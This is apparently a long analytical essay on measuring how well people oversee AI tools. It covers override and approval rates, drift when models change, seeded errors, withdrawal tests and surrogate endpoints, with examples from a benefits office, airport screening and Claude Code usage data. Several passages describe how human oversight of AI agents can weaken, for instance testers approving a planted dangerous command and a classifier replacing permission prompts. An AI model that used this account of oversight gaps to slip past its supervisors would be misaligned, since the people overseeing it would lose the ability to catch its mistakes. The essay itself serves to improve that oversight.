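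Removing formal rewards does not fully prevent gaming. People gamed KiroRank although it was an informal project, and Almog cites a companion study in which participants cut their reliance on AI even though the observer's opinion couldn't affect their pay and using the AI less lowered their chance of a bonus. Promising staff that a number won't affect their pay may therefore do little to prevent gaming while colleagues or managers can see whose number it is. Mitchell and colleagues warn that data from monitoring oversight can end up in performance evaluations, so staff may also have good reason to doubt the promise.

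Privacy seems more promising. In Maier's experiment, people received feedback on their own behaviour and could learn from it without trying to impress a manager. The benefits office could likewise show each reviewer her own acceptance rate and review times, and show managers only the team averages. Managers could no longer identify a weak reviewer from the log, but they could use her results on seeded errors and unaided claims, which are better evidence.

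## How an indicator's meaning drifts as tools change

An indicator can stop reflecting capability even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose a reviewer's override rate falls from 8.8 to 3.4 per cent in a year when the benefits office also updated its AI. She may have stopped checking, or the AI may have stopped making the mistakes she used to reject. If the AI improved, the indicator has drifted, because an override rate of 3.4 per cent no longer means the same thing about a reviewer as it did a year ago.

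Scores from different years are comparable only under a condition that psychometricians call measurement invariance. Let X be a person's score, θ her capability, and V the circumstances of measurement, such as the tool version, her group or the date. Invariance requires that, for every score x,

P(X ≤ x | θ, V) = P(X ≤ x | θ)

An indicator keeps its meaning only if people of equal capability have the same distribution of scores whatever the tool, group or date. Override rates almost inevitably fail this condition because they depend on how often the AI is wrong.

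Researchers use standard invariance tests to check whether a questionnaire still measures the same thing when it is repeated. The tests check whether the questions still group together in the same way, whether each question is still as strongly related to the attribute being measured, and whether people at the same level of that attribute still give the same average answer. *Talk2AI* (2026) applied these tests to two questionnaires that 770 people answered in four waves. Both passed, though one only just. The tests work because a questionnaire has several questions with fixed wording. An override rate is a single number calculated from a changing set of claims, so an office can't test it this way.

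### Two explanations of a falling override rate

The override rate is e·h + (1 − e)·f, where e is the AI's error rate, h is the reviewer's detection rate and f is the share of correct recommendations she rejects. For a reviewer like A in the earlier example, e is 10 per cent, h is 70 per cent and f is 2 per cent, which gives an override rate of 8.8 per cent. That rate falls to 3.4 per cent if either the AI's error rate drops to 2 per cent or her detection rate drops to about 16 per cent, while the other stays the same.

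| Per 1,000 claims | Before | AI improves | Reviewer's detection worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 70 | 14 | 16 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Override rate | 8.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 | 6 | 84 |
| Wrong final decisions | 48 | 26 | 102 |

The log looks the same whether the reviewer has got worse or the AI has improved, but the office makes four times as many wrong decisions in the first case. Both changes could also happen together. If the AI's error rate halved to 5 per cent and the reviewer's detection rate were 29 per cent, the override rate would still be 3.4 per cent.

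To tell whether the AI has improved or the reviewer has got worse at detecting its errors, a specialist has to re-decide recommendations the reviewer accepted. Among 100 of these, the specialist should expect to find fewer than one error if the AI has improved and about nine if the reviewer has got worse. Re-deciding a sample of twenty overrides wouldn't help much, because about 42 per cent of overrides are right if the AI has improved and 46 per cent if the reviewer has got worse, a difference far too small to find in a sample of that size.

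The improved AI also turns a helpful reviewer into a slightly harmful one. With the original AI, she reduced wrong decisions from 100 to 48. With the improved AI, she increases them from 20 to 26, because she still rejects 2 per cent of the correct recommendations and there are now few wrong ones to catch.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to show that accepting more advice can improve decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person. A sensible reviewer would adapt to the improved AI by rejecting a recommendation only when she is much surer that it is wrong. This is her best policy if accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a correct one are equally serious mistakes, and her ability to recognise errors (d′) stays at 2.6. She would then catch 41 per cent of the wrong recommendations and reject 0.3 per cent of the correct ones. Her override rate would be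 1.1 per cent, and 14 decisions in 1,000 would be wrong.

Her detection rate would therefore fall from 70 to 41 per cent without any loss of ability. Detection rates are better evidence than override rates, but they too can shift when the tool changes.

Experiments suggest that real people adapt only partly. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared advice of high and low reliability. When the advice came with a lot of information about its basis, people rejected wrong advice less often if the system was more reliable (d = 0.43). Across all conditions, reliability did not significantly affect how often people rejected wrong advice. For the benefits reviewer, an override rate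 between about 1 and 3.4 per cent would be compatible with undiminished ability.

### The mistakes that remain

Something like the benefits example has happened at Anthropic, where staff use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that between August and December the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Even if staff stayed equally attentive, one would expect fewer interventions because there were fewer failures to correct. But the figures don't rule out that staff also became less attentive, and the success rate comes from Claude's own classification of the sessions.

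Updates also change which mistakes remain. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29 per cent of two-point errors, 41 per cent of three-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. An update that left only two-point errors would therefore lower their detection rate to 29 per cent.

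In the same experiment, how well experts seemed to recognise errors depended on which responses the software recorded. Experts expressed disagreement with 44 per cent of the planted errors overall, but they revised only 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17 per cent where it was right. If a new version of the software stopped asking whether they agreed and recorded only revisions, the experts would appear to have lost most of their ability to recognise errors.

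### What counts as one decision

"Acceptance rate" can refer to different actions depending on the tool. A programmer using autocomplete accepts or rejects a few lines at a time. In a chat, she may take one paragraph of an answer and ignore the rest. With an agent, she may approve a plan and then leave the agent to work for an hour.

Even within one product, the same population can look compliant or demanding depending on the measure chosen. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents.

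The amount of work an agent does per instruction also varies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent took about ten actions per instruction on average. It took about five in typical novice sessions and about 12 in typical expert sessions, with Claude rating each user's expertise from the transcript. A count of AI actions per instruction would therefore make experts look the most dependent on AI.

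In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several of its plans so that an automatic classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Suppose a developer used to see 1,000 permission requests and reject 30 of them. If a classifier lets 900 routine actions through and sends her the other 100, including all 30 she would reject, her approval rate drops from 97 to 70 per cent. A manager might think she had become more vigilant, even though she would have made the same decision about every action.

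### A different mix of work

What people use a tool for can change even when the tool and its users don't. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 per cent.

If developers rejected 12 per cent of the agent's proposals when fixing code and 4 per cent in all other work, the shift away from fixing code would alone lower their overall rejection rate from 6.6 to 5.5 per cent. An office can correct for this by comparing rates within each type of work, as long as the types are narrow enough. For example, a reviewer's "housing claims" might include many more self-employed claimants than last year, and the correction would miss that.

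### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People also change how they supervise an AI as they get used to it. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

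With experience, users switch on automatic approval more often and also interrupt more often. A user who approves each action in advance can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but a user who has switched on automatic approval has to interrupt. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change of strategy, from checking every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Someone who looked only at approvals would conclude that people become careless with experience, and someone who looked only at interruptions would conclude that they become more watchful.

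That interpretation is reasonable, so a rising rate of automatic approval is not, by itself, good evidence of falling vigilance. But the data don't show that experienced users catch more errors. Only 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical interpretation of the same figures, emphasising how small the increase in interruptions is.

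Anthropic offers other explanations too. The product required manual approval by default, so some people may have changed the setting to suit themselves, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input. The figures also cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published them in February had averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that much are unusual, and may have supervised it differently from the start.

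Manual approval isn't strong evidence of vigilance. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one of each tester's permission requests with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify removing most manual approvals. Still, the test is more informative about vigilance than the 97 per cent approval rate because it used a known error. If nearly all requests are safe, careful users would also approve nearly all of them.

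Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Part of this difference may come from people who clicked through quickly and so reached more requests. If the difference is mostly due to fatigue or habit, a company whose developers move to longer sessions will see its detection rate fall, even though its developers would do just as well as before in a short session.

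### When a new model reads the logs

Companies often use a language model to turn conversations into scores, and replacing that model can change the scores of people whose behaviour hasn't changed. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) compared how successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash model, among other models, scored users' states. The comparison covered only scores that each model reproduced reliably when it rated the same material again, and some of these still differed systematically between models. A company that checks only whether its scoring model gives consistent results on the same material will therefore miss this problem.

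Suppose 40 per cent of students' exchanges with a chatbot are actually passive. The old scoring model detects 70 per cent of those and wrongly labels 10 per cent of the others as passive, so the measured rate is 34 per cent. The new model detects 90 per cent but mislabels 20 per cent of the others, which raises the measured rate to 48 per cent. A school could easily mistake this change of model for a sharp rise in dependence.

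Improving the scoring model can have the same effect. In a sample of agent actions from Anthropic's customers, Claude classified 73 per cent as having some human involvement. Anthropic checked such labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it detected no human, but sometimes detected one who wasn't there. A more accurate classifier would lower the figure even if people supervised their agents as before.

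### When students had AI outside the platform

An indicator's meaning can drift even when an organisation keeps its own software unchanged. The publisher McGraw Hill didn't add generative AI to the lessons or placement tests in ALEKS, its online mathematics platform, but after November 2022 students could use ChatGPT in another window.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, compared word problems with graph problems on the platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer. Graph problems were much harder to hand over because students have to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students had become faster at mathematics for some general reason, they should have sped up on both.

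An analysis of 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 found that college students' study time on word problems fell by an estimated 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The fall was 31.3 per cent in high school and 9.0 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. In a separate placement test, response times on word problems fell by 11.6 per cent when students were unsupervised but did not fall when they were supervised.

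The placement test also included some randomly assigned questions, which the researchers used to measure how much students had retained. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent under supervision and rose by 85 per cent without it. If students had previously answered 60 per cent of the word problems correctly in both settings, they would now answer about 53 per cent correctly under supervision and 74 per cent without it.

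This is strong evidence that the meaning of unsupervised correct answers changed. Before ChatGPT, a student who solved a word problem at home had probably worked it out. Afterwards, she might only have pasted it into a chatbot, and the log entry would look the same. Study time also became ambiguous, because a quick answer can come from fluency or copying. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that the platform uses unsupervised answers to decide what students have mastered, so it may now move some students on too early.

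The evidence that AI caused students to learn less is weaker. The supervised result comes from 6,698 answers, and its 95 per cent interval runs from a 2 to a 44 per cent fall in the odds. When the researchers modelled the change as a sudden step instead of a gradual trend, the estimated fall was 18 per cent and no longer statistically significant. Study time and test results also come from different groups of students, and the researchers couldn't observe who used AI.

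Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use predicts opposite results in the supervised and unsupervised tests. But there could be two causes. If disrupted schooling during the pandemic had harmed word problems more than graph problems, supervised scores would have fallen anyway, and cheating with AI could still have raised the unsupervised ones. Either way, unsupervised answers would have become a worse guide to what students knew. (Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has been an intern there.)

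### Anchor cases

The most direct way to separate changes in the person from changes in the tool is to keep some cases the same. The benefits office could store a set of old claims with the AI's original recommendations and mix a few into each reviewer's work every year. These anchor cases would stay the same even when the AI is updated. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) similarly recommends periodic tasks without AI, or with a fixed model, to isolate changes in the person.

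The set should include correct recommendations too, because, as Liu warns, someone who resists all advice can look resilient when the advice is wrong.

Anchor cases have several weaknesses:

- Reviewers may remember them, so the office has to replace some each year and keep enough of the old ones to link the years.
- Benefit rules change, which can make an old recommendation wrong for a new reason.
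- A reviewer who has adapted to a very accurate AI will reject fewer wrong anchors, as the fall from 70 to 41 per cent illustrates.
- Frozen mistakes become less typical of the mistakes that the current AI makes.

Changes in a single reviewer's detection rate are also hard to measure with so few cases. With 50 wrong anchors a year and a detection rate of about 70 per cent, the margin of error on the change from one year to the next is around 18 percentage points.

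### Running old and new tools together

When the office installs a new version of its AI, it could assign each claim at random to the old or the new version for a month. If the same reviewers override 8.8 per cent of the old version's recommendations and 3.4 per cent of the new one's in the same weeks, the difference can't come from a gradual loss of skill. The comparison is imperfect because reviewers who see both versions may carry habits from one to the other, particularly if they can't tell which they are using. It also requires the old version, which the vendor may already have withdrawn.

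A cheaper option is to run the new version silently, so that the software records its recommendations but doesn't show them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes this method for randomised trials. The office would learn how often the two versions disagree before any reviewer sees the new one. It would still need a specialist to decide which version was right, and it would learn nothing about how reviewers respond.

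Neither comparison shows how people change as they get used to one version. Wang and Baiocchi separate this habituation from everything else that changes over time by comparing people who have used an AI throughout with people who are seeing it for the first time on the same date:

change in the AI's benefit = change in the benefit to first-time users + habituation

Suppose access to the AI raises accuracy by 4 points in January but only 1 point in July. If reviewers who first receive it in July gain 3 points, then 1 point of the 3-point decline comes from other changes, such as greater experience on the job or harder claims, and the other 2 come from habituation. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changing behaviour at all. Their method assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial, so it would not suit software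 that the vendor updates every few weeks.

### Finding the cases that changed

Test designers use differential item functioning to find questions that are harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A mathematics question with difficult wording, for example, may disadvantage second-language speakers who know the mathematics. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used the method to compare people with chatbots, but the groups could equally be reviewers using two versions of a tool. For each test case, the analyst would fit

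log odds of a correct decision = b₀ + b₁R + b₂G + b₃(R × G)

where R is the number of other test cases the reviewer got right, and G is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new. If b₂ or b₃ differs clearly from zero, reviewers of equal ability do better or worse on that case with the new version. The office shouldn't then use the case to compare reviewers across versions.

To measure false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times for each of two tests. The analysis produced no false alarms on a university entrance exam. On a chemistry test, it wrongly flagged three questions more than 10 per cent of the time. All three were only weakly related to the rest of the test. An older, simpler method produced false alarms on many more questions.

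The method needs far more people than a benefits office employs. The two tests had 931 and over 4,800 human respondents. The method also can't detect a new version that makes every case equally harder, because R falls along with the result on each case and no case stands out. To detect such a change, the analyst needs some cases that the update couldn't have affected, such as claims decided without AI. The graph problems served this purpose on the mathematics platform, but Rismanchian and colleagues expect them to become less reliable as AI gets better at reading images and controlling a browser.

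### Rescoring old logs and retiring thresholds

When a company replaces the model that scores its logs, it can run the new model on last year's records. In the example of the passive students, the new model would give 48 per cent for both years, so the apparent rise would disappear. If rescoring everything is too expensive, the company can score a sample with both models and estimate a conversion between their scores, though the right conversion may differ between groups of users.

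Rescoring requires the original records, which a company may have deleted for privacy. It also corrects only for changes in the scoring. If last year's students wrote short questions to a chatbot and this year's give long instructions to an agent, a model that scores both may still misread one kind of record more often than the other.

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date as the AI improves. An office might have had good reason to investigate anyone with an override rate below 5 per cent when the AI was wrong about 10 per cent of claims. Once the AI's error rate falls to 2 per cent, the same rule would flag a reviewer who still catches 70 per cent of its mistakes and wrongly overrides it on another 2 per cent of claims, because her override rate would be only 3.4 per cent. Catching every mistake would raise her rate only to 4 per cent, so she could get back above 5 per cent only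 by rejecting more correct recommendations.

The office should therefore give each threshold an expiry date, and retire the threshold early if the AI, the interface, the mix of claims or the scoring model changes substantially. Renewing it would require a new comparison with known errors or with work done without AI. This is practical for software that changes once a year. If the vendor updates the AI every two months and the comparison takes three months, the threshold will always be out of date, and the office would do better to rely on the test results themselves.

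## Study designs that would validate or refute an indicator

Most studies that use these indicators were designed to test something else, such as whether AI helps people learn. An employer that wants to judge staff by an indicator needs a study that tests the indicator itself. It should decide before seeing the data which results would make it drop the indicator.

### Withdrawal tests

In the most direct test, the benefits office would record each reviewer's indicators for three months, then have her decide 60 new claims without the AI. If she gets about 80 per cent right, 60 claims are enough to estimate her accuracy to within about 10 percentage points.

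She should also take a test before the three months begin, because otherwise nobody can tell whether her skill has changed. To make two equally hard tests, the office can pair closed claims by type of benefit, length of file and past error rate, then put one claim from each pair in the first test and the other in the second. Half of the reviewers should take the tests in the opposite order, so that a small difference in difficulty doesn't look like a change in skill.

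This design can test whether reviewers who do better on the indicators also do better without the AI, and whether the indicators predict anything that the earlier test didn't. To refute an indicator, the study has to rule out a useful relationship, which a nonsignificant result alone doesn't do. With 40 reviewers and an observed correlation of zero, the 95 per cent interval still runs from −0.31 to 0.31. With 150 reviewers it runs from −0.16 to 0.16, which would be good evidence that the indicator is no use for judging individuals.

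If the office also wants to know whether the AI caused a loss of skill, it needs a comparison group without AI, because people improve with practice. In the puzzle experiment where Wu and colleagues varied the price of help, people who used no AI correctly placed 2.03 objects per minute in the first test and 3.86 in the last, a rise of 90 per cent in about an hour.

A test on a reviewer's first day without AI shows how she would cope with a sudden outage, including the disruption to her routine. A second test after four weeks without AI shows whether her skill comes back with practice. An indicator that predicts only the first-day score may help with planning for outages, but it isn't evidence of lasting skill loss.

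Withdrawal tests are cheap to run with volunteers. Wu and colleagues paid $9 for a session of about an hour, plus a bonus of up to $3.50. Their 150 recruits therefore cost less than $2,000 before any fees, though the team had to exclude 26. At the benefits office, two tests of 60 claims would take each reviewer about three working days, or longer if she works more slowly without the AI.

### Seeded errors at airports

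Airports have long planted errors in real work. Their threat image projection software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices it. The officer immediately learns whether the threat was a projection and, if it was, inspects the bag again without it. Under EU rules, officers who detect too few projected threats must have extra training.

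Such a score is useful for comparing officers only if it is reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) estimated it by correlating scores from different days or months. The correlations never exceeded 0.58 for cabin baggage, even with months of data, but reached 0.94 for hold baggage. The cabin images were probably too easy, since nearly everyone detected most of them, leaving little difference to measure.

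Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues found better results for cabin baggage in a much larger study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, which analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average detection rate stayed below 90 per cent. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. The number of images needed for 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, as detection rates climbed and officers became harder to tell apart. The officers may have improved or learned to recognise the images.

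Buser and colleagues also had a criterion, the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who were one standard deviation better at detecting projected threats had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of catching the real item. For an officer with the average success rate of 79 per cent, that would mean a rise to about 85 per cent. The projected images seem good for ranking officers, but they seem to overstate how many real threats officers would catch, because detection rates were higher for projected threats than in the covert tests.

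### How many errors to plant

For the benefits office, the number of seeded errors depends on the expected detection rate p and the margin of error m that it will accept:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating a detection rate of 70 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81 seeded errors. If the office plants an error in 1 per cent of claims, a reviewer has to decide 8,100 claims to see 81 of them, which takes more than 40 weeks at 200 claims a week. At 3 per cent, close to the rate at the airport, it takes about 14 weeks.

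Even 81 errors may not be enough to rank reviewers. If their real detection rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 81 errors give a reliability of about 0.8. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the reliability is about 0.5, and about half of the variation in the office's ranking scores is due to chance.

The office should also insert recommendations that it knows to be correct. In *EduPanel*, experts disagreed with 10 per cent of the AI's correct ratings as well as with many of the planted errors. The cabin baggage officers whom Hofer and Schwaninger studied raised alarms at rates ranging from 0 to 19 per cent when the software had projected nothing. Some of those alarms may have been justified, but officers probably also differ in how readily they raise one.

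Researchers can plant errors in the AI's recommendations to test whether an indicator that is easier to collect, such as review time, shows who notices the AI's mistakes. Suppose slow and fast reviewers catch the same share of the planted errors and wrongly reject the same share of correct recommendations. If the study is large enough to rule out a useful difference between them, the office should stop treating review time as a sign of who notices mistakes.

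### Problems with planted errors

Planting errors to test whether people catch them changes how well they catch them, because people search less effectively for things they rarely find. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared on 10 per cent of ordinary screens. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens with a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, and false alarms remained rare.

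If the AI errs on 1 per cent of claims and the office plants errors in another 3 per cent, mistakes become about four times as common. Reviewers may well become more alert, which is good for claimants, but the detection rate would then overstate how well they review when the planting stops. In a later experiment with two target letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared on the extra screens. So an office that mostly plants errors about savings might improve detection of those errors but have little effect on detection of others. To measure the effect, it could plant errors at different rates in randomly chosen teams and have auditors count how many of the AI's own mistakes each team misses.

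Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not which claims contain them. The office should also delay feedback until a claim is closed. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who meet threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it projected nothing. A benefits reviewer could make the same mistake after learning that a suspicious claim wasn't a test.

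Planted errors may also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 projected images, and 34 per cent of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for threats inside a bag. Officers could learn to look for these flaws instead of the threats.

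The AI's own past mistakes would look more natural, but the office has only those that somebody noticed, which are probably easier to spot. It could add mistakes of known types. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content, used near misses (a similar but wrong legal provision), overly broad categories and provisions that were irrelevant to the case. An average across these types would depend heavily on the mix, so the office should report each type separately.

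The most serious danger is that a seeded error affects a real claimant. A wrong refusal planted in a live claim could leave someone without money for rent. The office should use closed claims with invented names, and the software should block any resulting payment or letter. The office should also eventually tell reviewers the right answers, so they don't learn the planted mistakes. Each reviewer would need about four days to review 81 errors and an equal number of correct recommendations, and specialists would also need time to prepare the errors.

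### How unreliable scores hide a relationship

If either measure is unreliable, a study may find only a weak correlation between an indicator and capability even though the underlying relationship is strong. Under the usual assumption that the errors in the two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of indicator × reliability of test)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × √0.35 ≈ 0.35. A study needs about 20 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, but about 60 for a correlation of 0.35, so an office that tests 20 reviewers could easily discard a good indicator.

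Researchers can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by √0.35, but this magnifies the uncertainty. With 60 people, the 95 per cent interval around the observed correlation runs from about 0.11 to 0.56. After correction it runs from 0.19 to 0.94, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. The correction also doesn't help a manager who has to judge a reviewer by the unreliable score.

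Longer measurement is a better remedy. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Buser and colleagues found to fit their data well, gives the reliability of a measure k times as long as one with reliability r:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Collecting four times as much data raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8. The observed correlation would then be about 0.45.

### Several traits measured by several methods

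Campbell and Fiske's matrix can show whether two indicators measure different abilities or merely share a log. The office would need at least two abilities and two ways of measuring each. For deciding claims alone, it could use a withdrawal test and the own-verdict rate, meaning the share of claims on which a reviewer records a verdict before opening the AI's recommendation. For noticing the AI's mistakes, it could use seeded errors and the override rate. The correlations might look like this if the indicators pass or fail:

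| Pair of measures | In common | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-verdict rate and withdrawal test | Ability | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Override rate and seeded errors | Ability | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Own-verdict rate and override rate | Method (log) | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Withdrawal test and seeded errors | Method (known answers) | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Own-verdict rate and seeded errors | Neither | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Override rate and withdrawal test | Neither | 0.15 | 0.20 |

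The indicators pass if the log indicator and the test for each ability agree more closely than any other pair of measures. They fail if the log indicators agree with each other but hardly at all with the tests, in which case the log indicators may simply reflect how busy a reviewer was.

Unreliable tests can make a valid indicator appear to fail. Two log indicators with reliabilities of 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.4 would have an observed correlation of 0.36. That is slightly higher than the 0.35 in the earlier example, even though the true correlation there was 0.6. The office should therefore estimate every measure's reliability before drawing conclusions from the matrix.

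Every participant has to complete every measure, and distinguishing correlations of 0.55 and 0.30 with reasonable confidence takes about 160 participants. A matrix of three abilities, each measured by three methods, would be more convincing. It would contain 36 correlations, and the nine between measures of the same ability should be the highest.

### Random access to AI over time

None of these correlations shows whether AI changed what people can do. For that, researchers have to decide at random who gets it and for how long. Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating four effects, which depend on people's past access as well as their present access. Invented results for the sixth month of a trial illustrate them:

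| Months 1 to 5 | Month 6 | Correct decisions in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 80% |
| No AI | AI | 88% |
| AI | AI | 86% |
| AI | No AI | 75% |

- The global effect compares having AI throughout with never having it: 86 − 80 = 6 points.
- The immediate effect compares first-time users with people who have never had AI: 88 − 80 = 8 points.
- The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users: 86 − 88 = −2 points.
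- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost AI with people who never had it: 75 − 80 = −5 points.

In this example, the AI helps people while it works, but those who lose it do worse than if they had never had it. A trial that compared only permanent access with no access would measure the 6-point gain but not the 5-point loss.

The office should also calculate the effects separately for claims where the AI is wrong, because growing compliance with the AI can raise overall accuracy while letting more of its mistakes through.

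To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have AI, some never do, some gain it at staggered dates and others lose it at staggered dates. This leaves few people in each group. Their illustration, with 20 people and five periods, has ten groups of two people on average. In their simulations of growing compliance, the design needed at least 175 to 3,678 people, depending on how strongly past exposure affected behaviour, to estimate the average effect of AI more accurately than a cheaper alternative.

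The cheaper alternative randomises each decision, so everyone sees the AI's advice on some cases and not on others. This design can be badly biased, because someone who sees advice on half of her cases gets less used to it than someone who always sees it. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and long, constant exposure makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. Wang and Baiocchi's formula implies that a long trial with this design would understate the AI's benefit by 8 points. The design also can't estimate the skilling effect without further assumptions.

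People without AI have no override rate, so the office can't compare indicators across all the groups. It can test whether the indicators of reviewers who are about to lose the AI predict who will do worst without it, after adjusting for their earlier test scores. If scores fall by 5 points on average but fall equally for reviewers with good and bad indicator values, the indicator has failed to identify the people at risk.

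Indicators may still help explain an average effect. A benefit that shrinks over time could mean that people have started to accept everything the AI suggests or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. The acceptance rate would also help, because it should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

### Indicators as surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers often measure blood pressure instead of waiting years for strokes to occur. They call such a substitute a surrogate endpoint. An office uses an indicator the same way when it introduces a training course, sees the indicator improve and concludes that its reviewers have become more capable.

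Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates in 1989. As *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) explains, it requires the outcome to be independent of the treatment among people with the same value of the surrogate. If Y is capability, S the indicator and Z whether someone took the course, then

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

In practice, researchers usually check four things:

1. The course changes the indicator.
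2. The course changes capability.
3. The indicator is related to capability.
4. Among people with the same indicator value, those who took the course and those who didn't are equally capable.

An indicator that is correlated with capability can still rise while capability falls. Suppose that reviewers with an own-verdict rate 10 percentage points higher score 2 points higher without the AI. The office then pays a bonus for recording verdicts first. The average rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent, so a manager would expect the average unaided score to rise from 70 to 74. It falls to 67 because reviewers now type hasty guesses and no longer read the AI's explanations, from which they used to learn. Among reviewers with an own-verdict rate of 50 per cent, those without the bonus average 72 and those with it average 65, so the indicator fails the fourth check.

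Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that it can occur even in a randomised trial. Researchers randomise the treatment but not the surrogate, so unmeasured factors can still affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

Passing Prentice's test doesn't rule out the paradox either. Suppose unaided scores depend only on the own-verdict rate, with or without a bonus. They average 50 when the rate is 20 per cent, 70 when it is 50 per cent and 72 when it is 80 per cent. Without the bonus, every reviewer has a rate of 50 per cent, so the average score is 70. With the bonus, 60 per cent of reviewers rise to a rate of 80 per cent, while the other 40 per cent resent the scheme and drop to 20 per cent. The average rate rises to 56 per cent, but the average score falls to about 63.

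*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, which the bonus did not do for the resentful reviewers. Treated people must have outcomes at least as good as those of untreated people with the same surrogate value, which was not true of the reviewers who typed hasty guesses.

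Checking these conditions requires unaided tests in both groups, so the first trial doesn't save the office any testing. It could reduce testing later, but only for similar interventions, because a course and a bonus can raise the own-verdict rate by the same amount and still have different effects on capability. Measurement error can also make an indicator fail Prentice's test even when the behaviour it measures fully explains the change in capability.

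If an intervention improves the indicator but capability falls, the indicator can't be used by the office to judge interventions of that kind, though it may still help identify weak reviewers.

### A complete protocol

A national benefits agency with 360 reviewers in 72 teams of five could combine these designs in a trial lasting about seven months. The best time for the trial is just before the agency introduces the AI, when no reviewers are used to it and the teams without it only have to wait longer to get it.

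1. **Baseline.** Every reviewer decides 60 closed claims without AI and takes a short test of reading speed.
2. **Indicators fixed in advance.** The agency publishes the formulas for the override rate, median review time and own-verdict rate, along with the values it considers good and the rules for discarding data.
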